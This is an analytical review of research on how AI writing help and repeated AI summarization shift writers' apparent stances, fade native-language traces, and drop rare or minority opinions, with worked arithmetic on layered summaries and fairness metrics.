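With AI help, writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale), more confident (7.8), more optimistic (9.6) and less angry (3.7). Readers found the paragraphs clearer and 23.4 points more informative. All three models shifted nearly every measure in the same direction.

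The paragraphs also seemed more alike to readers, with variety falling on 22 of the 29 measures. One reason is that AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those near the top gained 2.6. Hesitant writers caught up with confident ones, so readers lost a way of telling them apart. This matters when the hesitation is part of the view, as when someone supports a policy but has a doubt that few others share.

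The size of the change depended heavily on what the model received.

| What the model received | Average change across 20 scales, in points |
|---|---|
| Agreement rating only | 10.5 |
| List of reasons | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

Only the last two rows fully qualify as restatement. A model that receives only a rating has to invent the reasons for it, and will probably choose typical ones. Giving the model the whole paragraph roughly halved the distortion. The figures for extremity and confidence above combine all these conditions, so they probably overstate how much a model changes a finished draft when polishing it.

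Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI help made the impressions less accurate. But none of the 29 measures recorded whether a particular reason stayed in the text, so a paragraph could lose its most unusual argument and still score well on all of them.

Two later studies tested whether the changed impressions affect what readers do. In one, 802 readers received 20 pence per round and decided how much to give a paragraph's author, knowing that the sum would triple and the author could return some of it. They gave 1.56 pence more to authors who had AI help. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a statement before and after reading a paragraph about it. Their ratings moved 1.41 points further after AI-assisted paragraphs than after human-written ones.

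The effects on trust and persuasion were both larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. For paragraphs with little distortion, the advantage in trust was 0.58 pence and there was no significant advantage in persuasion. For the most distorted paragraphs, the advantages were 2.49 pence in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that distortion drives the effects. Quality may explain part of the pattern, because AI changed weak paragraphs most, and readers may trust and believe good paragraphs more than poor ones.

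### Why writers chose the AI version

Writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. They had already written their own, so convenience can't explain the choice. In 52% of those cases (about a third of all cases), they said the AI version reflected their opinion better than their own text did.

Some of the writers who felt better represented by the AI version may well have been right, which is a serious reply to the worry about distortion. A first attempt at 100 words on compulsory vaccination is an imperfect record of what someone thinks. People who find writing hard may sound unsure of things they firmly believe, and a more confident paragraph could correct that. However, readers' impressions became less accurate on average, which counts against this explanation for writers in general.

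On a scale where 50 is neutral, writers rated their acceptance of AI making their writing clearer at 81, but of AI making their political stance seem more extreme at 35. They also generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their emotions or background. They still approved paragraphs that did these things, probably because it is hard for writers to notice that a stranger would find their paragraph a few points more extreme. People with more at stake might check more carefully, although the AI-written peer reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues studied suggest that professionals don't always do so.

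### Warnings, a prompt and reranking

Writers may accept these changes because they don't know about them, so Röttger and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. In a study of 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up warning, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. It appeared before they edited and again before they chose a version. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. However, the warnings were general and did not point to the sentence that had become stronger, which would have given the writer something to correct.

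The researchers next tried to change the AI paragraphs themselves, in a test with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. The model worked from lists of reasons, the condition that had produced the largest shift toward extremity in the main study. Without any changes, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. Adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced this to 6.2 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The instruction may have helped a little, but most of the effect remained.

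A method called reranking worked better. The model wrote ten candidate paragraphs from the writer's reasons, using the Verbalized Sampling method described earlier. A reward model trained on the main study's ratings predicted where readers would place each candidate on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly for). A second one predicted, from the list of reasons, where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. The system then compared how far each lay from the midpoint:

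δ = |candidate − 50| − |writer − 50|

A positive δ means that the candidate seems more extreme than the writer. The system chose the candidate with the smallest value of w × |δ|, where w is 0.688 if δ is positive and 0.448 otherwise. These weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to each kind of change.

Suppose the writer's own paragraph has a predicted score of 70, and two candidates have predicted scores of 76 and 62. Their values of δ are 6 and −8, which give weighted scores of about 4.1 and 3.6. The system picks the paragraph at 62, even though 76 is closer to the writer's position, because the rule allows some softening to avoid exaggeration. The weighted score also doesn't depend on which side a paragraph takes, so a candidate at 30 would get a perfect score, though a model working from the writer's reasons should rarely produce such a paragraph.

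Reranking cut the added extremity from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but it also cut the share of cases in which writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph, from 58.9% to 48.8%. The paragraphs had lost some of what writers liked, with the boosts to perceived confidence and clarity each shrinking by about 27% and the boost to perceived knowledge by 17%. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others.

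Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build less distorting assistants unless someone resolves this trade-off. The trade-off was moderate, however, since writers still preferred the reranked version in almost half of cases. The method also corrects only one measured quality at a time, which is a harder problem for unusual viewpoints. A paragraph can match the writer's predicted stance exactly but give somebody else's argument for it, so developers would need new data and another reward model to preserve a rare reason.

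### More neutral or more extreme

The models were given different material in the two studies, which may explain why the findings on stance seem to conflict. In the happiness trial, heavy users often began with an open question or a request for ideas. Such a prompt doesn't name a side, so a model can easily answer it by surveying both. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the rating, the reasons and the paragraph all indicated a side, and the model wrote a clear and confident case for it.

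The two studies also measured stance differently. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted whole essays into for, against and neutral, while Röttger and colleagues had readers judge how extreme each writer seemed. Someone might rate their agreement with a policy at 65 out of 100 and write a paragraph that includes a doubt. If AI removes the doubt, readers may place the writer at 70, but a judge with three labels would record "for" both times. An essay that weighs both sides can also sound very confident and still count as neutral.

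The input probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. The self-driving-car essays took clear positions, yet GPT-5 mini still softened the opponent's conclusion. Kashefi and colleagues had told writers to cover advantages, disadvantages and a counterargument, which gave a model plenty of material for a more balanced ending. The models may also be biased toward self-driving cars. Neither group varied topic, length and type of input separately, so their results don't show how much each one matters.

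The studies also differ on emotion. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words from a standard list and found that general revisions added both negative words (24% to 38% more) and positive ones (37% to 54% more). Röttger and colleagues' readers, however, saw less anger and disgust. A word list can count "hazard" as negative even in a calm sentence, so an edit that replaces a blunt complaint with a list of hazards would raise the count while making the text calmer.

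Both sets of results support the narrower claim that AI help can make a text take a side more or less strongly, depending on the task. An official reading an AI-assisted comment therefore can't safely infer from its tone how firmly the resident holds the view. Someone with a mild preference may sound certain, while someone who let the model work out an answer may sound undecided.

### Traces of a writer's native language

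AI help also changed what readers assumed about the writers' backgrounds. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, AI help roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker and increased the odds that a writer seemed more educated about fivefold.

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two language models to guess an author's first language ("L1") from the abstract of a research paper. The options were American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Published abstracts contain few outright errors, so the clues are mostly writing habits. In older papers, for instance, authors from East Asia used fewer articles such as "the", and authors from continental Europe used more subordinate clauses.

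For computational linguistics papers published up to 2015, the better of the two models guessed correctly 73% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Its accuracy fell to 65% for papers from 2016 to 2022 and 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Only the first drop was statistically significant. It coincided with the spread of neural machine translation, so the traces had begun to fade before researchers could use ChatGPT.

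Rewriting had a larger effect. Utami and Sasano had language models rewrite the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency. Accuracy on the oldest group fell from 73% to 48% after GPT-4o rewrote it, and to 38% after a smaller model, Gemma 3, rewrote it. Correct guesses for British English fell from 56% to 11% after GPT-4o's rewriting, while those for American English rose slightly.

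Chinese was an exception in the published papers, remaining about as easy to identify in 2023–2025 as before 2016. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese models, which could normalize English differently, but they have no direct evidence of which tools those researchers used. Rewriting can still weaken traces of Chinese. When GPT-4o rewrote the oldest Chinese abstracts, correct guesses fell from 92% to 53%.

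These figures probably overstate what happens in practice, because few researchers have a model rewrite every abstract in full. The reported averages also combine light proofreading with heavier rewriting. The guessing models learned from ordinary abstracts, so they may miss clues that rewriting changes but doesn't remove. And Utami and Sasano inferred native languages from names and workplaces, which would misclassify someone with a Chinese name who grew up in the United States.

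Many writers will be glad to lose the signs that English is their second language, since readers who don't notice can't hold it against them. But sometimes the original wording is part of the evidence for what the writer is saying. If a resident complains that council notices are too hard for people who learned English late, a flawless version of the complaint makes the problem look smaller.

Labeling a text as AI-assisted would not restore what it has lost, and *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) points out that the label does not show whether the text still reflects its author's style. The paper also warns of "double erasure", in which heavy rewriting makes a text hard to trace to its author and hard to recognize as AI-written. It proposes a setting that would let people choose how much of their style an assistant keeps.

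## Rewriting and summarizing the same text repeatedly

People often use one AI output as the input for another. *ORACLE* (2025) describes a system that turns news into strategic briefings. A language model summarizes each group of related articles, then combines those summaries into a briefing on several subjects. If a group is too long for the model to read at once, the system summarizes it in parts, then summarizes those summaries. The briefing can therefore be three summaries away from an original article. Some developers also use layered summaries to monitor AI systems.

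A change that is too small to notice in one restatement could build up over several, or it could happen once and then stop. Researchers test which happens with transmission chains, in which each participant receives a text from the previous one, performs a task on it, such as rewriting or summarizing it, and passes the result on, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists ran the first such chains with people.

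### Transmission chains and attractors

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six language models. They started from 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Each chain repeated one of three tasks: rephrasing the text without changing its meaning, writing a new text inspired by it, or continuing it. Only the first task is restatement. At each step, the model saw only the latest version. Five runs from each text gave 100 chains for every combination of model and task.

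In one of the comments, the writer told someone that they were not friends. The writer complained that this person had falsely accused them of lying and then run away, and quoted the person's sneers about the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the comment was a calm note beginning "I need to end our friendship". The main complaints remained, but the quotations and insults were gone, and the writer now seemed to be ending a friendship that the original said did not exist. After 50 rounds of "continue" instead, the same comment was a tribute to a dead friend.

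Perez and colleagues scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each score, they then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's value after 50 steps from its value at the start:

final = I + s × initial

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. An attractor is a state toward which texts drift whatever they said at first, and its position is the value that the line leaves unchanged. If we call that value x\*, then x\* = I + s × x\*, which gives

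x\* = I / (1 − s)

Subtracting this value from both sides of the fitted line gives

final − x\* = s × (initial − x\*)

Fifty steps therefore multiply a text's distance from the attractor by s. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s, the share of the distance that disappears. A strength of 0 means no pull, and a strength of 1 means every text ends at the same value. Texts converge whenever s is between −1 and 1, but a negative s gives a strength above 1.

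Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1, and its line has an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.4. The attractor's strength is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, and its position is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The table shows an angry text and a cheerful one going through three successive chains.

| | Start | 50 steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry text | −0.80 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Cheerful text | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
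| Gap between them | 1.70 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The columns beyond 50 steps assume that the same line continues to apply. Perez and colleagues checked a similar assumption by estimating attractors from the first 10 steps and comparing these predictions with the texts at step 50. They judged by eye that the predictions matched the texts well enough.

The researchers found an attractor for every combination of model, task and score. Any slope between −1 and 1 counts as an attractor, so an attractor's strength is more informative than its existence. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. The difference in strength between these two was 0.22 to 0.42. The tasks differ in more than how much freedom they give the model, so the researchers also asked one model for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More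 freedom again produced stronger attractors, except for length.

Toxicity had the strongest attractor of the four scores, close to zero. Positivity changed much less when models were only rephrasing. The direction of change could also depend on the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini tended to lengthen them. Results after a single step were poor predictors of results later in the chain. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first step but more toxic by the ninth.

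An attractor in this sense is only a position on a scale, so two texts with opposing views can reach the same positivity score.

### Paraphrase cycles

Repeated paraphrasing can also make the wording repeat in a cycle. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in succession. One sentence described the filibuster as stopping 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh version, it was a safeguard against a majority "dominating the minority". The eighth version changed "dominating" to "overpowering", the ninth changed it back, and "steamrolling" never reappeared.

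Wang and colleagues measured such cycles by comparing each version with the one two steps earlier. They used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance, so a perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On the English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. By comparison, a direct paraphrase in a related test had an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, which would correspond to a score of 0.32.

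The cycles continued when the researchers alternated between four models or four prompts. Replacing words with synonyms in 5% of the text after each round only lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73. After the first paraphrase, the models were mostly swapping synonyms. A cycle may therefore do little further harm to the meaning, and models with stronger cycles tended to preserve meaning better. But the first paraphrase may already have removed something that further rounds will not restore.

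Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates at each step and kept the most probable, which favors familiar wording. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of choice matters. When models always picked the most probable next token, they soon fell into loops. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When GPT-4o mini picked tokens with some randomness, more than two-thirds of its 500-step chains were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps.

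These results conflict less than they seem to, because Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed from earlier ones in any way, while Wang and colleagues measured similarity. A chain can keep producing new sentences that are all very similar. Even in the random chains, each distinct sentence appeared about three to five times on average. Most of the models in both studies are old, although Geng and colleagues also alternated GPT-4o mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that some sentences still reappeared.

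### Distortion through repeated translation

Wording can settle down while facts continue to change. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver had been fined after a load of slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai with Llama 3.1 8B, the item said that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it. After 100, it said that a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock.

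The researchers used a second model to split each translated text into separate facts and check them against the original. Translation through French reduced accuracy little. With Llama, news articles lost 4.5 times as much accuracy on average through Thai as through French, and with Mistral 7B they lost more than five times as much. The least accurate chains used both models and passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round. Their accuracy was about 5% after ten rounds, or 50 translations, and 4% after 100.

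Stricter instructions and less randomness both preserved more of the original. With randomness close to zero, accuracy in the French chains dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Repeated rephrasing in English also reduced accuracy, and the decline had not clearly leveled off after 100 rounds.

These models had only seven to nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and much stronger models are now available. The Thai results in particular probably reflect small models' weak Thai more than the quality of translation today. The accuracy measure can also miss the loss of an unusual viewpoint, because it checks only the facts that remain in a text. A version that drops one resident's objection can still get a perfect score.

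### A 2026 test that followed arguments

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, come closer to measuring what happens to a view. They did not replicate the earlier experiments exactly, but ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text on a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash. At every step, the model had to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent, so the task was closer to summarizing than to paraphrasing, and the model was partly following instructions when it left things out.

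One text was an invented news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. A councilman had voted against it, warning of cost overruns. About nine of the article's 26 details survived, and its length fell from 195 words to about 50. The town's name survived in every chain and the 6–3 vote in 30% of them. Only 1% of people who read the final versions could identify the councilman who had objected.

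A second text set out three perspectives on how organizations should handle personal data, and an average of 0.91 remained at the end. Ghafouri and Ferrara counted a perspective as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some that survived in other words. The text also changed from describing what different people believe to listing considerations or principles, although it rarely took a side.

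They also tested arguments about whether to allow apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each text contained two strong and two weak arguments. By "weak" they meant arguments that come to mind less readily and persuade fewer people. At the end of the chains, 25% of the key concepts from the strong arguments remained, compared with 14% of those from the weak ones. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well.

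Competition between arguments seems to explain part of this gap. The environmental argument for apartments kept 34% of its concepts when it was the only argument in the text, but only 14% when it appeared with the other three. On average, competition lowered the share of concepts kept by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, though with only eight arguments this difference could be due to chance.

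The chains also produced a clear attractor for how certain a text sounds. Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4. The gap between the more hedged half and the more assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which is an attractor strength of roughly 0.9 by Perez and colleagues' definition. A furious objection and a tentative one would probably sound much the same after such a chain.

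After 100 steps between AI agents, 96% of the posts that began as anxious still read that way. When the researchers then asked the model, as a last step, to share the text with a human reader, the figure dropped to 27%, and most of the posts became hopeful.

This is the best evidence so far that repeated AI summaries filter arguments, but it comes from one model and a handful of texts. It also does not show what happens to a minority view, because each argument had its own paragraph, whereas a real minority view may be one comment among hundreds. The older studies are less directly relevant because they measured tone, length, difficulty, factual accuracy and recurring wording.

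### The arithmetic of layered summaries

Without direct measurements, simple arithmetic can show how much layers of summary might matter. Suppose a summary of comments on Mill Field feeds into a report on every site in the district, which then feeds into a briefing for councillors. If the objection about the sound of the weir has a 70% chance of being kept at each of these three layers, it has about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of reaching the councillors. An objection about traffic with a 98% chance of being kept at each layer has about a 94% chance of reaching them.

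| Layers | Survives each layer with 0.7 | Survives each layer with 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 98% |
| 2 | 49% | 96% |
| 3 | 34% | 94% |
| 5 | 17% | 90% |

After one layer of summary, the traffic objection is 1.4 times as likely to be present as the weir, and after three layers it is 2.7 times as likely. Testing only a single summary would therefore understate the difference the councillors see.

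The calculation assumes that surviving one layer doesn't affect the chance of surviving the next, and that this chance is the same at every layer. The library experiment contradicts this. If the details had disappeared at a constant rate until 34% remained after 100 steps, about 21 of the 26 would have remained after 20. Instead, most of the loss had happened by then, and the number leveled off at about nine. Details that survived the early steps were much less likely to be lost in later ones.

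One possible reason is that every layer used the same model with the same instruction. In the extreme case, the model would always keep the same 70% of unusual objections and drop the other 30%. An average of 70% would then remain after three layers, not 34%. But the same kinds of objection would be lost every time, and running the summaries again would not recover them.

Later layers can also be more likely than earlier ones to drop a point, because they have to fit more material into a short text. If the weir's chances of surviving the three layers were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, it would reach the councillors 25% of the time.

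Common views are more likely to survive because they appear in more comments, even if the model treats every comment alike. Suppose the traffic objection appears in four groups of comments that are summarized separately, and each summary has a 0.7 chance of keeping it. The chance that at least one summary keeps it is 1 − 0.3⁴, or over 99%, again assuming independence. The weir appears in only one comment, so it has only one chance of being kept. A large difference in how often views survive therefore doesn't prove that the model prefers typical arguments.

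Finally, the multiplication assumes that a view stays lost once a layer has dropped it. *ConCise* (2026) supports this with a result from information theory: if each summary depends only on the previous one and on new material, a later summary can't contain more information about an early fact than an earlier one did. A model might still restore a traffic objection by guessing, because such objections are common, but it is very unlikely to guess the weir.

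Going back to the original comments keeps each summary from depending only on the one before it. According to *SPD-RAG* (2026), Ou and Lapata found in 2025 that merging summaries in layers can amplify invented content, and proposed replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the source. The next summary could then include the weir, provided the system retrieves the one comment that mentions it.

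## Summarizing many opinions at once

A tool that summarizes thousands of comments usually chooses which comments to process, sorts them into groups, names the groups and then writes the summary. A rare view can disappear at any of these stages, even before the tool starts writing.

### From comments to prose

Summarizing many opinions starts with selecting which ones to give the model, because it can take in only so much text at once and processing more text costs more. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) gives both reasons for shrinking the input, and adds that models tend to overweight majority views when nobody controls the mix of opinions they receive.

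Some comments are lost before any are selected for a summary. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on regulations from 44 US federal agencies. Only about 71% were usable after processing, because some records were unreachable and software could not read some of the PDFs. The usable share was 43% at one agency and over 95% at several others. An objection in a badly scanned letter may therefore never reach the model that writes the summary.

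The simplest way to select comments is to draw them at random. Suppose a tool draws 100 comments from 1,000.

| People who hold the view, out of 1,000 | Chance that the sample misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 30 | 4% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 1 | 90% |

Sampling comments at random is fair to every individual, since each comment has the same chance of selection. But if only one person mentions the sound of the weir, a sample of one comment in ten will miss that person nine times out of ten.

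To reduce their material, Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and had a model extract claims only from representative comments in each group. This is sensible when a campaign persuades thousands of people to send the same letter. However, some people add a sentence of their own to the template. Their comments will probably still be grouped with the campaign's, and the model may never see the added sentence. The researchers were building a dataset, not a summary, but agencies also receive large numbers of form letters, and at least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze comments.

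A tool's designers also decide in advance what counts as a point. From each regulation, the same researchers extracted only the provisions that require, permit or forbid something, and left the agency's reasoning for later work. Many comments attack that reasoning, for example by answering one scientific finding with another, and a system built this way cannot link them to any of the provisions it extracted.

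The next stage is grouping. *Traceable by Design* (2026), which describes a system for analyzing 4,325 responses to an EU consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act, notes that earlier tools mostly grouped whole documents or sorted them into topics. If a three-page submission is about traffic except for one paragraph about a weir, a tool that groups whole documents will file all of it under traffic. Embeddings also track topic more closely than stance, so supporters and opponents of the same housing proposal can end up in one group.

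Each group then needs a name. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) gives an example with three questions from train passengers, two about booking a ticket and one about canceling a ticket and getting a refund. The model summarizes the group as "Questions about booking train tickets." The refund request is still in the data, but someone looking for complaints about refunds would have no reason to open that group. The paper describes this as a limitation of any method that represents a group by a single text, and suggests allowing a short list of subtopics. Naming a group from its most central responses, as Mahajan did, carries the same risk, because the central responses are the typical ones.

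Some systems go further and keep only one answer from the largest group. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tested this rule on model-generated answers and warns that, where reasonable people differ, it discards the minority view without any sign that a choice was made. The rule changed little in those tests because the model's answers were already very similar. Public comments vary more, so the rule would discard more.

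Finally, the model writes the summary, and runs out of room. Suppose 1,000 people comment and the summary has six sentences. If space follows numbers, a view held by 30 people earns

0.03 × 6 = 0.18 sentences

If a six-sentence summary of 1,000 people's opinions gives each view space in proportion to its support, a view held by 3% of them gets three or four words, assuming 20 words to a sentence. That is enough for "and some other concerns", but not for a reason. A view would need about 167 supporters to get a full sentence. A human summarizer who followed the same rule would face the same problem, so the omission of a 3% view from a short summary is weak evidence of anything peculiar to AI.

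### Earlier research on fair summaries

Concern about majority views crowding out others is older than large language models. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues trace it to systems that copied sentences from product reviews. Hu and Liu's well-known 2004 system chose sentences about each product feature partly by frequency, so a complaint from one customer had little chance of being included. Later systems wrote their own sentences and could blend opinions. In 2021, Amplayo and Lapata described "opinion smoothing", in which a system merges detailed and varied opinions into one overall sentiment.

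In the first studies of fairness, from about 2019, researchers mostly tested whether summaries reflected the social or demographic groups in the source. A summary that drew equally on men and women could pass such a test and still leave out an argument that few people in either group had made. Around 2023, researchers began to measure directly how well summaries covered opinions.

Researchers have not agreed on what to count when measuring whether a summary is fair. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025), human raters listed each distinct positive and negative opinion in a set of product reviews, then checked which ones a summary mentioned. If a summary mentioned 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones, it leaned negative. A complaint made by one customer therefore counts as much as a complaint made by twenty. But the rating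 only compares coverage of praise and criticism, so a summary that dropped half of each would count as balanced.

*REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) aims to represent opinions in proportion, using prompts that frame the task in terms of how frequent each opinion is. Earlier methods required users to change a model's settings, which few people do, or to tell it how opinion was divided, which they often don't know. The new prompts made summaries fairer, most clearly with larger models. They may not do much for a very rare view, however, because the proportional share for a view held by 3% of people is only 0.18 of a sentence in a six-sentence summary.

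### DeliberationBank

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025, later revised), Zhu, Yang and colleagues describe DeliberationBank, a dataset they built to test how well current models represent individual people.

One study used ten questions on subjects such as tipping, refugees and health insurance. Half were open-ended and half asked people to take one of two sides. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, giving 3,000 in total. Five language models then produced 750 summaries of groups of these opinions.

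Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six judges per summary. Each judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Judges also compared the summary with a second one.

Scoring every summary against every opinion would have taken too many people, so the researchers used the human judgments to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that predicts the four ratings from a question, one person's opinion and a summary. It takes about 0.03 seconds per opinion, compared with more than 8 seconds for most of the general-purpose LLM judges they tried.

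They then tested 18 models on the original 3,000 opinions. Each model summarized sets of 10 to 300 opinions, three times per set. DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion in the set. They prompted the models for "an overall summary" with any statistics given as percentages, not absolute numbers. The prompt did not require minority views, so a model could follow it and still leave them out.

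| Model | Average score over the four qualities |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | 0.617 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.615 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.594 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.550 |

The highest and lowest scores of all 18 models are in the table, and they are only 0.07 apart, even though Qwen3-0.6B is a tiny model. The scale makes these numbers look worse than they are. The researchers converted a rating r to a score with

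score = (r + 1) / 8

so the lowest rating, 1, becomes 0.25 and the highest, 5, becomes 0.75. (The comparisons between summaries use the rest of the range.) Scores of 0.55 and 0.62 therefore correspond to ratings of about 3.4 and 4.0, between "neutral" and "slightly good".

An average like this barely changes when a summary leaves out a rare view. Suppose 3% of people hold an opinion, and they all rate a summary 1 for representing them if it leaves the opinion out and 5 if it includes it. Including the opinion raises their scores by 0.5, which raises the average for representativeness by 0.015. Since representativeness is one of four qualities, the overall score rises by less than 0.004 if nothing else changes. The margins of error in the results are 0.003 to 0.006, so the difference between the two summaries would be hard to detect in the ranking.

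Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, and then leveled off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models fail to use larger sets. That may be right, but the same arithmetic could make even an excellent summarizer's scores level off. After 100 opinions it has probably seen nearly all the common views, and whatever it learns from the next 200 will matter to too few people to change the average much.

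Models did better when opinions were concentrated, as on tipping, than when they were more scattered, as on internet influencers. Eleven of the 18 models also scored higher on two-sided questions than on open-ended ones. This is consistent with the space problem, since a summary can fit two positions more easily than twenty.

### Two definitions of a minority

To look at minority views separately, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would be good or bad for the United States, and the other how AI had changed the participant's life. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Those who answered "Yes" formed the minority group, and everyone else, including those who were not sure, formed the comparison group.

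Every model's summaries represented the minority group less well. The gap in representativeness reached 0.08 on tariffs, or roughly two-thirds of a point on the five-point rating scale, and was about 0.02 on AI, or roughly one-sixth of a point. The researchers think the tariff gap was larger because fewer people described themselves as a minority on that topic, which made their views easier to overlook.

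People can be wrong about what most others think, so the revised paper adds a second definition that doesn't depend on anyone's self-description. It treats an opinion as a minority one if it is a statistical outlier, meaning that it lies unusually far from the rest. A generic rule of this kind, which need not match the paper's own in detail, measures how far each opinion's embedding lies from the average embedding:

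d_i = ‖e_i − ē‖

Opinion i is an outlier if

d_i > μ + kσ

Here e_i is the embedding of opinion i, and ē is the average of all the embeddings. μ is the average distance from ē, σ is the standard deviation of the distances (a measure of how much they vary), and k sets how strict the rule is. If μ is 0.50, σ is 0.08 and k is 2, any opinion more than 0.66 from ē counts as an outlier.

With the outlier definition, the gaps on the two questions were 0.03 and 0.04. Over all ten original questions, the gap was 0.036. The researchers also compared randomly chosen groups to check that splitting off some of the opinions doesn't produce a gap by itself.

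The two definitions picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of under 10%. For example, someone who thinks the tariffs will help, and believes that most Americans disagree, may say so in ordinary words. Reversing a text's stance may change its embedding very little, so this opinion would lie close to the opinions of people who think the tariffs will hurt. Someone who goes off topic or writes in an unusual style could be an outlier while agreeing with everybody. Neither definition measures how many people hold a view.

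### Is the gap in the summaries or in the judge?

DeliberationJudge produced all of these scores, so its errors matter as much as the models'. The scores seem to show that models leave minority views out of their summaries, but they could also reflect the judge's mistakes.

DeliberationJudge's ratings correlate with people's ratings at about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. The next-best judge in the main comparison reached 0.20, although GPT-5, when given five examples, reached 0.42 on representativeness, compared with DeliberationJudge's 0.50. Even a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Random errors largely cancel out across hundreds of opinions, so they can't easily explain a gap that appears for every model, but an error that is always in the same direction could.

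The judge's training makes such an error plausible. Each of the 4,500 raters wrote an opinion and then rated a summary of other people's opinions, sometimes as few as ten. Raters with common opinions would usually find them in the summary, but raters with unusual opinions usually would not, because nobody in the group had expressed them, and would give low ratings. A model trained on thousands of these cases could learn to give unusual opinions low scores without properly checking the summary. In the later tests, it would then score them low even when the summary included them.

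The random groups can't rule this out. A randomly chosen group contains about the same share of unusual opinions as everyone else, so it would show no gap whether the error came from the summaries or the judge.

Most of the people who called themselves a minority were not outliers, so any bias the judge has against unusual text would explain the outlier gaps better than the 0.08 gap on tariffs. But the judge might have learned that people on one side of the tariff question tend to give lower ratings, which would also look like a minority gap.

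The real gap could also be larger than the measured one. A model trained to predict noisy ratings tends to predict scores near the average, which brings its high and low scores closer together.

Researchers could take a summary that omits an unusual opinion, add a sentence that states it plainly, and see whether the judge's score for that opinion rises. Better still, they could show the summaries to the people who described themselves as a minority and ask how well the summaries represented their opinions.

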